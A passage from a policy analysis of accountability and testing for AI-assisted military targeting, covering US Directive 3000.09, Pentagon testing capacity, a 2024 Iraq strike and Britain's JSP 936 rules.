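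It would be fairer to give each organisation duties that it can carry out. The database owner would answer for the content and date of each record. The supplier would answer for showing dates and grades correctly and for stating plainly what the software does not check. The commander would answer for the decision to strike on the information shown, including when a date is missing. Each also needs the power to act. If the database owner discovers a batch of incorrect records, it should be able to suspend them everywhere without waiting for the commander.

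The Pentagon already has a stricter rule for software. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and makes developers fully accountable for it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A similar record for each target would let investigators tell whether an error came from a bad database entry or a bad inference.

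Without such records, the military may not know which strikes to investigate. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Two years later a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

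### US rules and the Pentagon's test office

Directive 3000.09 requires two extra reviews by senior leaders for some autonomous weapons, one before the programme enters the acquisition process and one before use in the field, according to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose office rewrote the directive in 2023. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, so a program that proposes 1,000 sites to a human needs neither review, even though a drone that selects one truck by itself may need both. Other rules on buying and testing software still apply to the program.

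Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, the directive draws its boundary in the wrong place, because it exempts decision-support systems from the extra reviews on the ground that a human approves their recommendations.

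In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also requires agencies to use reliable, robust AI and to test it for security and reliability, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

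The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes another provision, which would bar companies from disabling or modifying without prior approval any AI system that US forces depend on. This would help testers, since a supplier couldn't quietly replace the version they examined. But a supplier that discovers a poisoned model will need a fast way to get approval for a repair.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect AI. It calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and it created a board that can waive internal requirements, including those on testing, unless they are set by law. Delay can leave staff with an older tool that makes more mistakes. Automated playback can be repeated on a 30-day schedule, but exercises with staff will be hard to fit in, and test results from one model are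 weaker evidence about the next.

Congress added security duties in the defence authorisation act for 2026. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, Finch, who works for the security firm Everfox, welcomes the act's provisions on protecting AI models and their training data. He recommends "zero trust", which means treating all data entering or leaving a network as untrusted until a check shows it is safe. Such checks can stop malware and impostors, but they would let through an outdated hospital record from a trusted database.

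Section 1533 of the act sets up a team to oversee the assessment of the Pentagon's AI models, and the team has until June 2027 to produce a standard framework. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, including for realistic simulated ranges where evaluators can stress-test decision-support systems. The framework will address the problems described here better if it requires tests with degraded data feeds, because a secure model can still give a wrong answer from a false report.

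The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services and their suppliers would judge whether equipment works. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems. Six months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46, and ended its contractor support, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders check whether those tests are hard enough.

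A Senate proposal could add to this concern by creating a command for robots and autonomous systems with its own budget and its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work beside users may learn faster about real conditions, but a command that wants to field a system would also judge whether it is ready.

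### The British approach

Britain's rules are broader. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It makes senior officers in the ministry's main organisations responsible for how those organisations develop and use AI. The rules apply to a British decision-support system even if a human makes the final choice.

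A senior officer responsible for a whole organisation's AI still can't tell whether one building's record is out of date. Teams would have to cover that level of detail in each system's assurance case, down to naming the person who monitors each feed. Outsiders can't tell how well they do this, because the ministry doesn't appear to publish results from testing its decision-support systems with degraded feeds.
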